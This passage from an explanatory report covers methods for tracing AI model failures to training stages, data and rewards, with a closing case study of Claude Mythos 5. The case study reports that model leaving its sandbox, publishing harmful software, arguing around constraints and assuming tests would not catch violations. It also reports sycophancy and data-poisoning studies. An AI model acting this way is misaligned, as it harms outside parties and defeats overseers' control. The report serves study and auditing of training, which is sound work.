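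where θ′_K are the parameters the model would have ended with if the stage's updates had never happened and all the others had. If the answer is a failure, a positive τ means that the stage made the failure more likely.

To derive the estimate, take a single step t of plain gradient descent, in which each step subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient. Skipping step t changes the parameters by exactly the size of that update, δ = θ_{t+1} − θ_t. From then on, the real run and the imagined one train on the same data but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ. For a small δ, the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the same table of curvatures that influence functions use. The next step therefore turns δ into

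δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ.

Each later step multiplies the difference by its own matrix of this kind, and the product of all these matrices is the propagator P. The gradient of the test score then converts the remaining difference in parameters into a difference in score:

estimated τ = ∇γ(θ_K)ᵀ P (θ_{t+1} − θ_t).

For a whole stage, Zhang and colleagues add up the estimates for its steps.

With one parameter, the propagator is an ordinary number. Suppose a step changes the parameter by 1.0, and in each of the next ten steps the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1. Each of those steps multiplies the change by 0.9, so 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, remains. If the test score rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, the first step's estimated effect is about 0.70. After 50 such steps, only about 0.5% of the change would remain. If the curvature is negative, the change grows, reaching about 2.6 after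 ten steps when the learning rate times the curvature is −0.1.

Real training usually adds momentum, which keeps a velocity v made up of past gradients, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Skipping a step then changes both the parameters and the velocity, so the method carries two differences forward:

new δ_θ = [I − η(H + λI)] δ_θ − ημ δ_v

new δ_v = (H + λI) δ_θ + μ δ_v,

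where μ is the share of the velocity that survives each step and λ the strength of the weight decay. The velocity can matter a great deal. If the loss is flat, μ is 0.9 and the velocity starts at zero, a single gradient eventually moves a parameter ten times as far as it did in its own step.

Only the gradient of the test score depends on the question being asked, so an investigator can do the rest of the calculation once and then score a stage's effect on any number of prompts.

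### How well the estimates match retraining

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of models retrained without the stage. The simplest tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In one, a small network trained on 100 digits that included only one 4, inserted partway through. The method correctly estimated that this step had the largest positive effect on recognising 4s. Across five MNIST settings, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.95 with the retraining results. The table gives the correlations for three harder tasks, each with three training stages.

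| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photos of celebrities (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The estimates did better than an adapted version of DVEmb in eight of these nine cases. DVEmb, from *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, carries the effects of individual examples forward in a similar way but assumes a simpler optimiser.

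Each correlation is computed across test examples for a single stage. A high correlation means that the method can identify which examples that stage affected most. It doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, because estimates that were all ten times too small would correlate just as well. It also doesn't show that the method can identify which of two stages mattered more.

Adding up single-step estimates is likely to give the wrong size for a stage's effect, because each estimate treats its step as the only one skipped, and later steps in the same stage would partly make up for a single missing one. Suppose a stage starts at a distance of 1 from the best value of a parameter, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Ten steps move the parameter by 0.65, but the single-step estimates add up to only 0.39. A hundred steps move it by almost 1, but the estimates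 add up to 0.0003. A long stage can therefore seem to have had almost no effect because no single step was indispensable, just as none of Tülu 3's 250 false-invention questions was indispensable on its own.

The remedy is to subtract the checkpoint before the stage from the one after it, then carry the whole difference forward through the later stages. The proof that Zhang and colleagues give for their error bound in fact analyses this version. The bound is proportional to

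D² × exp(2ηΛ(K − t₁)),

where D is the total size of the stage's updates, t₁ its first step and Λ a measure of how unstable training is. Doubling the updates quadruples the bound, which also grows exponentially with the number of steps since the stage began. Estimates should therefore be best for short, late stages. For the very last stage, however, nobody needs an estimate, because the checkpoint saved before it is the model without that stage.

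Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the method can rank parts of training. They divided one CelebA run into ten slices and estimated how much each had strengthened the model's association between hair colour and gender. Skipping the two slices with the highest scores lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, which reduces its probability by about 11%. Skipping the slice with the lowest score raised the log-likelihood by 0.086. Results for toxic comments were similar. Skipping slices at random would be a useful comparison, since any model that trains on less data may learn the association less well. The researchers at first said their method could remove such correlations, but in their latest text they claim only that it finds the stages involved and guides further work.

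The method also works less well when the cause is spread across many batches. In an image classifier trained on deliberately poisoned data, it clearly identified the poisoned batches when bad examples filled whole batches, but when every batch contained a few, the scores no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones.

### When the log is worth keeping

Keeping and processing the log can take more computation than retraining. For Pythia 410M with LoRA, the largest model in the timing tests, ordinary training on 8,000 comments took 979 seconds. Logging raised that to 1,049 seconds, and the later calculation took another 1,497, so the extra work equals about 1.6 ordinary runs. Retraining without each stage in turn, starting from saved checkpoints, takes the equivalent of (N − 1)/2 runs for N stages of equal length, or one run for three stages. Estimates from the log save time only with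 five or more stages, unless noise means each rerun must be repeated. Full training of small image models took three to six times as long with logging as without.

No one has tested the method on a full pipeline with human feedback. All of its language-model experiments were about detecting toxic comments, and none involved preference pairs, a reward model or reinforcement learning. Real post-training can also have many more than three stages. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight, from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF.

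Two of the method's assumptions also fit such pipelines badly. It assumes gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each parameter's steps separately. It also assumes that every later batch would have contained the same data, which isn't true of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues regard large models as an open question. For a chat model, the estimates could at most suggest which stage to rerun first.

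### Teaching a model to name its data

The second method puts the information in the model instead of a log. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each dataset a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model then trains on each example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and answer. In the other, a special debug token precedes the prompt and the dataset's tag follows the answer. For prompt x, answer y, debug token d and tag z, training minimises the average of

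−log π(y | x) − β log π(y, z | d, x),

where β sets the weight of the second form. In normal use the model simply answers, but when a developer adds the debug token, it also gives a tag.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to single documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, they taught models to cite the identifier of a supporting pretraining document and tested this on synthetic data. Mo and colleagues chose whole datasets because developers usually remove or reweight data at that level.

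DebugLM was tested on two models with 8 billion parameters each, trained in two stages. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on four datasets, which covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and unsafe requests. The second was reinforcement learning on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the dataset that a new question came from, averaged over the five datasets. The other methods were given only the answer, written by a model trained in the same way but without tags.

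| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate 1B classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

The task was easy because the five datasets differ so much that comparing word sequences is enough to reach 94% accuracy. DebugLM traced every answer from the second stage correctly, but so did every other method except BM25. WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset, so its answers look different from all the others. This test therefore can't show whether the tags would distinguish two stages that train on similar material.

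Mo and colleagues then turned two of the free-answer datasets into questions with two options and told the model to reply with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, while the other methods failed, in some cases almost completely. The researchers conclude that the model has learned where its knowledge came from and doesn't rely on style. However, the other methods had only a single letter as input, while DebugLM also had the question. A classifier given both the question and the answer would be a fairer comparison.

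Other results have similar limits. DebugLM correctly traced all 576 questions about the invented authors that a language model had rewritten, but they all had the same correct tag, so recognising the subject was enough. For answers that combined two sources, the team sampled ten replies and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them, even alongside wrong ones. The success rate was above 99% at a normal temperature, but 82% for Llama when sampling almost always chose the most likely token.

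The training may also weaken a model's general abilities. With DebugLM, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, and Qwen's fell from 70.1% to 68.7%. Some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the tags.

### Does a tag name a cause?

During training, the correct tag is always the dataset that contained the example. The model therefore learns to estimate the probability of each dataset given the prompt and the answer, which is a measure of how closely they resemble that dataset. The tests measure the same skill, and none involves removing a dataset to see whether the behaviour goes away.

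A model can attribute an answer to a dataset that resembles it but did not cause it, as happened in Mo and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3 8B answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2% afterwards, yet the trained model attributed every WMDP answer to the WMDP dataset. Most of the correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had, so by the counterfactual definition the dataset was not their origin. The model could not have given the true source, because earlier training data had no tag.

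A tag is also ambiguous when a habit spreads from one dataset to prompts that resemble another. Tülu 3 learned to use sympy from numinamath, but adding LaTeX to a MetaMathQA question can trigger the habit. A tag based on the question would name MetaMathQA, and one based on the answer would name numinamath. Only the second would help someone fix the problem. Training DebugLM on datasets with a similar failure whose source is well established would show whether its tags are based on the question or the answer.

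DebugLM can also be made to refuse questions of the kind found in a particular dataset. A developer does this by putting the debug token and then the dataset's tag before the prompt. The model refused nearly all such questions and almost no others. The team had trained it to refuse whenever the tag matched the question, so a refusal shows only that the model identified the question as that kind. Unlike an ablation, it doesn't show how a model that had never been trained on the dataset would answer.

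The tags are still a quick way to choose which dataset to search first. But they exist only if the developer adds them during training, and a separate classifier can give similar hints without changing the model.

### Checkpoints and optimiser states

Tracing a failure to its origin requires basic records of the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for letting inspectors verify that large training runs follow agreed rules, describes a "training transcript" made up of the settings, including the random seed; the training data, in the order it was used; and the intermediate checkpoints. With this transcript, investigators can compare checkpoints, look up which data the model was being trained on at any moment, and start a rerun from the middle. Even a complete transcript doesn't allow an exact rerun of a long stage, because small differences in how the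 hardware computes make two runs drift apart.

A checkpoint can include the optimiser state as well as the parameters. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter, and a run that restarts without them behaves differently at first. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured how much space each part takes for Llama 2 models.

| Model size | Parameters | Optimiser state | Settings and other metadata |
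|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5.8 GB | 35 GB | 20 MB |
| 7B | 13 GB | 82 GB | 40 MB |
| 13B | 25 GB | 148 GB | 80 MB |

At these sizes, saving a 7B model every 40 billion tokens during a run as long as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 14 terabytes, or 1.9 terabytes without the optimiser states. Testing a checkpoint for a failure requires only the parameters, as does rerunning a later stage that starts with a fresh optimiser. Resuming in the middle of a stage requires the full state. So it makes sense to save the parameters often and the full state at a few points, such as just before a change in the data or the reward.

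Compression can also make checkpoints smaller. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that shrinks parameters 16-fold and optimiser states by half. The method works partly by rounding numbers, so a team should first check that a restored checkpoint fails as often as the original.

Each checkpoint also needs a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that people can tell which file a later stage started from. Yahia and colleagues found that, even in OLMo 2's very thorough release, the published base version of the 1B model differs from the final checkpoint of the midtraining run that supposedly produced it. They think this may explain part of the change in performance at the start of post-training. Anyone comparing those two checkpoints could attribute to supervised fine-tuning a difference that existed before fine-tuning began.

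Good checkpoints can make a question about origins simple to test, as *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. Its language models learn to recover text from noise instead of predicting the next token. The team saved a full training state every 20 billion tokens and kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up. This sacrificed some final performance, but it let the team start a new stage from any saved state.

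At every size, the models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Oba and colleagues suspected that the training format was the cause. It added noise to every part of a text, so the models had never been trained on a clean prompt followed by a noisy answer. At 1.9 trillion tokens, they started a branch in which about half the texts began with a clean passage, and let the original run continue as a control. Both runs used the same documents in the same order up to 2 trillion tokens. In the branch, clean prompts began to help at every model size, and the loss on the original task rose by only about 1%. Since the two runs differed only in format, the old format was evidently why clean prompts had not helped.

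### The order of the data

To explain why a failure appeared between two checkpoints, investigators need to know which documents the model trained on between them, not just which datasets went into the stage. Oba and colleagues compute the document order from a seed, so they don't have to store it. Their code can list the documents used in any training step, and it checks that the regenerated order matches what the model was trained on.

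This doesn't work for pipelines that select or mix data during training, which have to save the state of the data loader. *Zephon* (2026) reports that in tests of one such system, the saved state was about 3 megabytes and hardly grew between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Saving the state therefore takes little space, but automatic clean-up can delete the data it refers to. *BatchWeave* (2026) describes a system in which batches and the lists of their contents can be deleted once every part of the training job has saved a later checkpoint, so a team that wants to trace failures has to copy the lists before then.

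Records can also be wrong, for example because of a bug in the data loader, and rerunning short segments of training can reveal this. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) save the parameters, optimiser state and batch order at the start of each segment. They then rerun randomly chosen segments and check that the resulting parameters match the saved ones, apart from tiny numerical differences. If a tenth of the segments are wrong, checking 22 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong segment.

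Nguyen and colleagues designed the system to detect fraud and tested it on models with at most 500,000 parameters. It uses 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint, because it deletes the segments that nobody selects for checking. Deleting them isn't suitable here, because an investigator tracing a failure might need them.

### Rewards and rollouts

For reinforcement learning, the transcript has to include each version of the reward model, the instructions given to any model judge, the code of any automatic checker, the weight of each reward signal and the strength of the KL penalty. Developers should also save each signal's score separately, because the total doesn't show which signal made one answer score higher than another.

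Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for predicted clicks, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If quality has a weight of 1, B wins only when clicks have a weight above 0.4. An investigator who has the separate scores can recalculate the totals for any weights and see which rollouts would have been rewarded. Recalculating takes much less compute than rerunning the stage, but it doesn't show what a model trained with the new weights would have written.

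Developers should save the rollouts too, because a seed can't reliably regenerate them. Eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each of the 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning data would take up about 34 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. That is roughly a third of one full training state for a 7B model. Each rollout should be saved with its scores, the probability of each token and a record of which checkpoint generated it. Developers can use the probabilities to detect a mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates.

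### Where model-written data came from

Developers often build new datasets out of old ones, but few document this well. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to reconstruct the ancestry of 83 popular post-training datasets from web pages, papers and code repositories. They found 430 datasets connected by 971 links. One maths dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a test of mathematical ability. It had inherited them from other datasets rather than taking them from the test directly.

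An ablation can mislead if copies of the removed examples remain elsewhere in the training data. In open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples are redundant because the collection includes both a dataset and a larger one that contains it. If an investigator removes only the smaller dataset and the failure remains, the copies in the larger one may be the reason. It is therefore worth searching the rest of the training data for the same examples before removing a suspected dataset.

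For each example that a model wrote, the developer should record the model and its version, the prompt, any filters or edits applied to the answer, and the dataset the prompt came from. If the example is a recycled rollout, the developer should also record the checkpoint that produced it and the reward used. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and with such records it could have counted how many of these came from rollouts that scored highly under the Nerdy reward.

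## Testing a suspected cause, and what to report when none is found

The methods described so far identify suspected causes, such as a dataset, a group of preference pairs or a reward signal. A suspected cause counts as a finding only if retraining without it reduces the failure rate by more than chance would explain, and by more than removing other data would. Many published investigations do not run this test, often because of the cost.

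### From suspicion to finding

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful tests of this kind in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples with influence functions and retrained without the highest-ranked fifth, and the rate fell to about 40%.

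A five-point drop is weak evidence by itself, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by that much and a model may learn less from a smaller dataset. The team therefore trained 12 models per condition, one for each combination of four initialisations and three data orderings. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate, while removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

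They also trained separate models on each tenth of the ranking. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence across the whole range, from about 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth to about 20 points above it. A ranking that was accurate only for a few extreme examples wouldn't produce this gradual rise.

The ranking came from answers to the test questions, so it might have worked only for those questions. The team got the same results when they computed the ranking from half of the questions, but they still tested on all 44. A stricter check would test on only the other half.

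A last check is whether filtering the data damaged anything else. Models trained on only the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, down from about 95% to just under 80%, so they had partly just learned less from the fine-tuning. That would have been a loss if the fine-tuning had taught something useful. Goodfire's filtering experiments on OLMo 2 included such checks, along with random removals.

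Repeated runs matter even more in reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. Ten fine-tuning examples started the habit, and a bonus reward strengthened it. After three runs with identical settings, the model showed the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. With that much variation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points.

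In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the rollouts that had earned the bonus lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change the rate in any run. The comparison with random removals makes this result convincing, even though the 15-point drop amounts to only three prompts.

### When removing data changes nothing

A dataset may still be the cause of a failure even if removing the suspected examples doesn't fix it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The team ranked the preference pairs with Goodfire's probe method and removed as many as 60,000, but the model remained as sycophantic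 as before.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often. To test this, the researchers kept the prompts, generated new answers with other pairs of models and trained 15 versions. The logarithm of the ratio between the two answer-writing models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained versions gave in. A random 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so removing over 70% of the dataset would not have helped.

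In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open model families and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible. In their test of pushback, Olmo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 60.5% of the time after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. The log-odds rose by only 0.14, compared with 1.2 in Blank and colleagues' test, so the high starting rate doesn't explain the disagreement.

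The two tests probably measure different things. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated through four levels, up to invented citations, while Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "Are you sure?". Anyone claiming that DPO causes sycophancy therefore has to say which test they mean. The studies also differ in their evidence, since Blank and colleagues changed the preference data and retrained, while Yang and colleagues compared existing checkpoints and measured how strongly each dataset activates a sycophancy direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not causally definitive.

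### What a successful fix leaves open

Developers often find a fix for a failure before they find its cause, but a successful fix is evidence for a suspected cause only if it was more likely to work under that explanation than under the alternatives. Suppose a failure came either from a faulty reward or from pretraining text, and training on good examples has a 90% chance of working in both cases. If it works, the odds between the two explanations stay the same. Now suppose that removing the reward has a 90% chance of reducing the failure if the reward caused it, and a 10% chance if it didn't. If removing the reward reduces the failure, the odds in favour of the reward explanation increase ninefold. Much of the evidence in Anthropic's inquiry into blackmail was of the less informative kind, like the first example.

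Training a model on the test it failed can hide the fault. A clean result on fresh prompts puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but if the developer has trained on those prompts, or on close copies, the same result provides almost no evidence about other situations. The model may have learned to behave well only in the few settings the testers thought of. Developers can avoid this by setting some prompts aside before attempting a fix, preferably with different settings and wording, and never training on them.

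### Checking attribution methods against retraining

Attribution methods are meant to predict the effect of retraining, so the natural test is to retrain. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each and record its output on a test question. The score is the rank correlation between these outputs and the method's predictions, averaged over many questions.

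Noise in the retraining lowers this score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that, for an ordinary correlation,

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of runs averaged for each subset and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was only 0.39. Estimating the noise and correcting for it reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

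Measuring the effect of single examples takes far more runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs of the smallest GPT-2 to measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) needed hundreds of seeds on a small network before the correlation between predicted and measured effects approached 90%.

### Planted faults and simple baselines

Planting a fault takes less work, since the researcher already knows the right answer. The best-known benchmark that does this is *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is built around three uses of attribution: choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts.

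For the toxicity task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones above the harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.01. The attribution methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

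| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The attribution methods often misidentified refusals as the kind of answer being refused, which is a serious weakness for searching real post-training data.

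In Jiao and colleagues' results, a simple baseline came first in 10 of 11 comparisons: one of two for choosing pretraining data, all three for choosing fine-tuning data and all six for toxicity. They count classifiers, word matching and hidden-state similarity as baselines because none of them estimates influence. In the fine-tuning comparisons, both gradient methods did slightly worse than the average of three random selections.

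Gradient methods performed best at tracing facts after the team changed names in the training text so that word matching no longer worked well. With Pythia 1B, the best gradient method found 50% of the supporting texts among its top 50 results, compared with 38% for hidden states and 31% for BM25. With Llama 3.1 8B, it barely beat hidden states, 62.6% to 62.5%.

Recognising bad examples is also different from finding the ones that affect the model's behaviour. In a half-good, half-bad set of advice, Paulo and colleagues found that the classifier WildGuard separated the two halves almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions. But removing the examples that influence functions ranked highest changed the model's misalignment at least as much as removing those WildGuard ranked highest. A classifier is a good first choice when the bad examples look bad, but retraining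 is still needed to confirm its results.

A newer benchmark helps explain why gradient methods fail. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts and changed one property of the data at a time. When a single document taught each fact, the influence approximations TRAK and EK-FAC found about 90% and 70% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, they found less than 10% and 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

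The loss, −log p, is part of the problem. Its gradient contains a factor of (1 − p), so a word the model predicts with 99% confidence counts only a hundredth as much as it would without the factor. After training, the words that state a fact are often among the most confidently predicted. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and used only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of documents found, depending on the method.

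In a further test on an older benchmark, the top-ranked documents were removed and the model was retrained with eight seeds. When TRAK ranked the documents, accuracy fell by 8% with the factor and by 40% without it. An earlier conclusion that attribution had failed may therefore have depended on the choice of loss. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a similar benchmark built from invented articles and look-alike decoys.

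Tracing failures to reinforcement learning is harder still. Nautiyal tried to find the training steps that had rewarded "frobnitz" answers. Ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did over four times better than chance and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. Attribution to single rollouts was unstable. With two fresh sets of answers from the same checkpoint, it picked out the rollout with the behaviour 62% and 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

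An investigator can also try several methods and report only the one that gives a convenient answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods and found little agreement between those that use gradients, hidden states, embeddings and shared words. If each of 12 independent methods had a 5% chance of wrongly implicating a particular dataset, at least one would do so 46% of the time. The true figure is lower because related methods make correlated errors.

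The description of the failure also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the best way to describe the failure depended on whether the planted examples had wrong answers or mismatched explanations. It is safest to choose the method and the description before seeing any rankings, or to report every combination tried.

Planted faults usually have a concentrated cause, but real faults may not. A benchmark made only of planted examples would not have shown that Goodfire's probe would fail on sycophancy in Olmo 3.

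### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

During a cybersecurity exercise, a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, where it published harmful software that outside computers installed. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of this and three other incidents. In July, it had written that the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation, but it now considers that claim too strong because it relied on what the model said it believed. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour in the incident biased reasoning, meaning that the model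 interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and tried to find out which part of training had caused it.

The researchers first built 12 scenarios that led Mythos 5 and other models to reason this way. They ran each scenario five times on every checkpoint, and a model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. They also searched reinforcement learning transcripts for milder cases, in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The table shows each finished model's average test score and the percentage of training episodes that a classifier flagged.

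| Model | Test score | Flagged early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7–5.9 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Models going back to Claude 4 mostly scored between 4.5 and 5.9, so the newest models are a clear improvement. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before this inquiry, so training on the test can't explain the lower scores. But the test doesn't seem to measure whatever made Mythos 5 unusual. Several older models scored worse on it, yet Mythos 5 was the most prone to leave its sandbox or act against outside parties when Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents.

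The rate of flagged episodes fell or stayed roughly level during training, and Anthropic concludes that its environments do not obviously encourage the behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because rewards could have pushed the rate up while other training pushed it down by the same amount, and a level average can hide an increase in a few environments. The flagged rate is also a poor guide to the test score, since Mythos 5 had the lowest rate late in training and one of the worst scores among these five models. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases relate to the incident.

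In 42.1% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. It argued that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5%. A separate search found reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused as simulated in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mainly in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Within the task families sampled, the rate of these acts fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training.

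Even a share as small as 0.025% can matter. The false-invention questions that taught Tülu 3 to deny true statements were about 0.027% of its fine-tuning data. A reward can act differently from an example answer, so this comparison shows only that the flawed tasks shouldn't be dismissed for being rare. A more direct check would compare the rewards of flagged and unflagged rollouts on the same task, as OpenAI did for goblins. Anthropic's analysis gives the rates but not the rewards.

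### The experiment with alignment environments

In the most informative test, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, which had an average score of 5.2, and trained a second branch from it with more alignment environments. In one type of environment, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second branch reached an average score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

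The experiment is good evidence that more of this training would have reduced biased reasoning. It doesn't show where the bias came from, since such training might work whatever the origin. Each branch is a single training run, so the repeated tests measure variation in the model's answers but not variation between runs of the same training.

A related suspected cause is the removal of early alignment environments from the model's training. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The second version also had a new penalty for needless clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The later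 branch used a broader set of environments, so it doesn't measure the effect of that decision. Running the new test on the version with the early environments would come closer, although the two versions also differ in the penalty.

Anthropic reports that it found no single root cause and does not fully understand why the behaviour was so severe in Mythos 5.

### What a negative result is worth

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence against a suspected cause when the search was likely to find it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that one family of environments caused a failure. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a cause, finding nothing lowers the probability to 23%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability is still 51%. Developers can estimate this chance by planting a known cause in a smaller training run and giving the transcripts to investigators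 who don't know what it is. Without this estimate, readers of a report that says "we found no single cause" can't judge how likely it is that the search missed one.

It also leaves open a cause spread thinly across many environments, like the one that Blank and colleagues found in the preference data.

A report on an unresolved failure is most useful if it grades each conclusion separately. A causal claim is measured if someone changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It is inferred if the evidence favours it but nobody has made that change, as with the connection that Vetter and colleagues draw between villain stories and misaligned personas. It is unknown if the evidence fits other explanations about as well. Here is one way to grade Anthropic's findings:

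| Conclusion | Grade | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment environments reduce biased reasoning | Measured | More training runs of each branch |
| Dropping the early alignment environments made Mythos 5 worse | Inferred | Testing the version that had them, then changing only the environments |
| Reinforcement learning did not encourage biased reasoning | Inferred, weakly | Comparing rewards for flagged and unflagged rollouts |
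| Flawed computer-use tasks taught Mythos 5 to dismiss real consequences | Unknown | Retraining without those tasks |

A report that finds no cause should give the smallest effect that each test could have detected. If runs vary by 3 percentage points and each condition has three runs, a test will miss a real effect of 5 points about half the time, so "no effect" would be too strong a conclusion. The report should also list any suspected causes that were not tested. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to further transcripts and to employees for an initial eight weeks, so outsiders can check at least part of its account.
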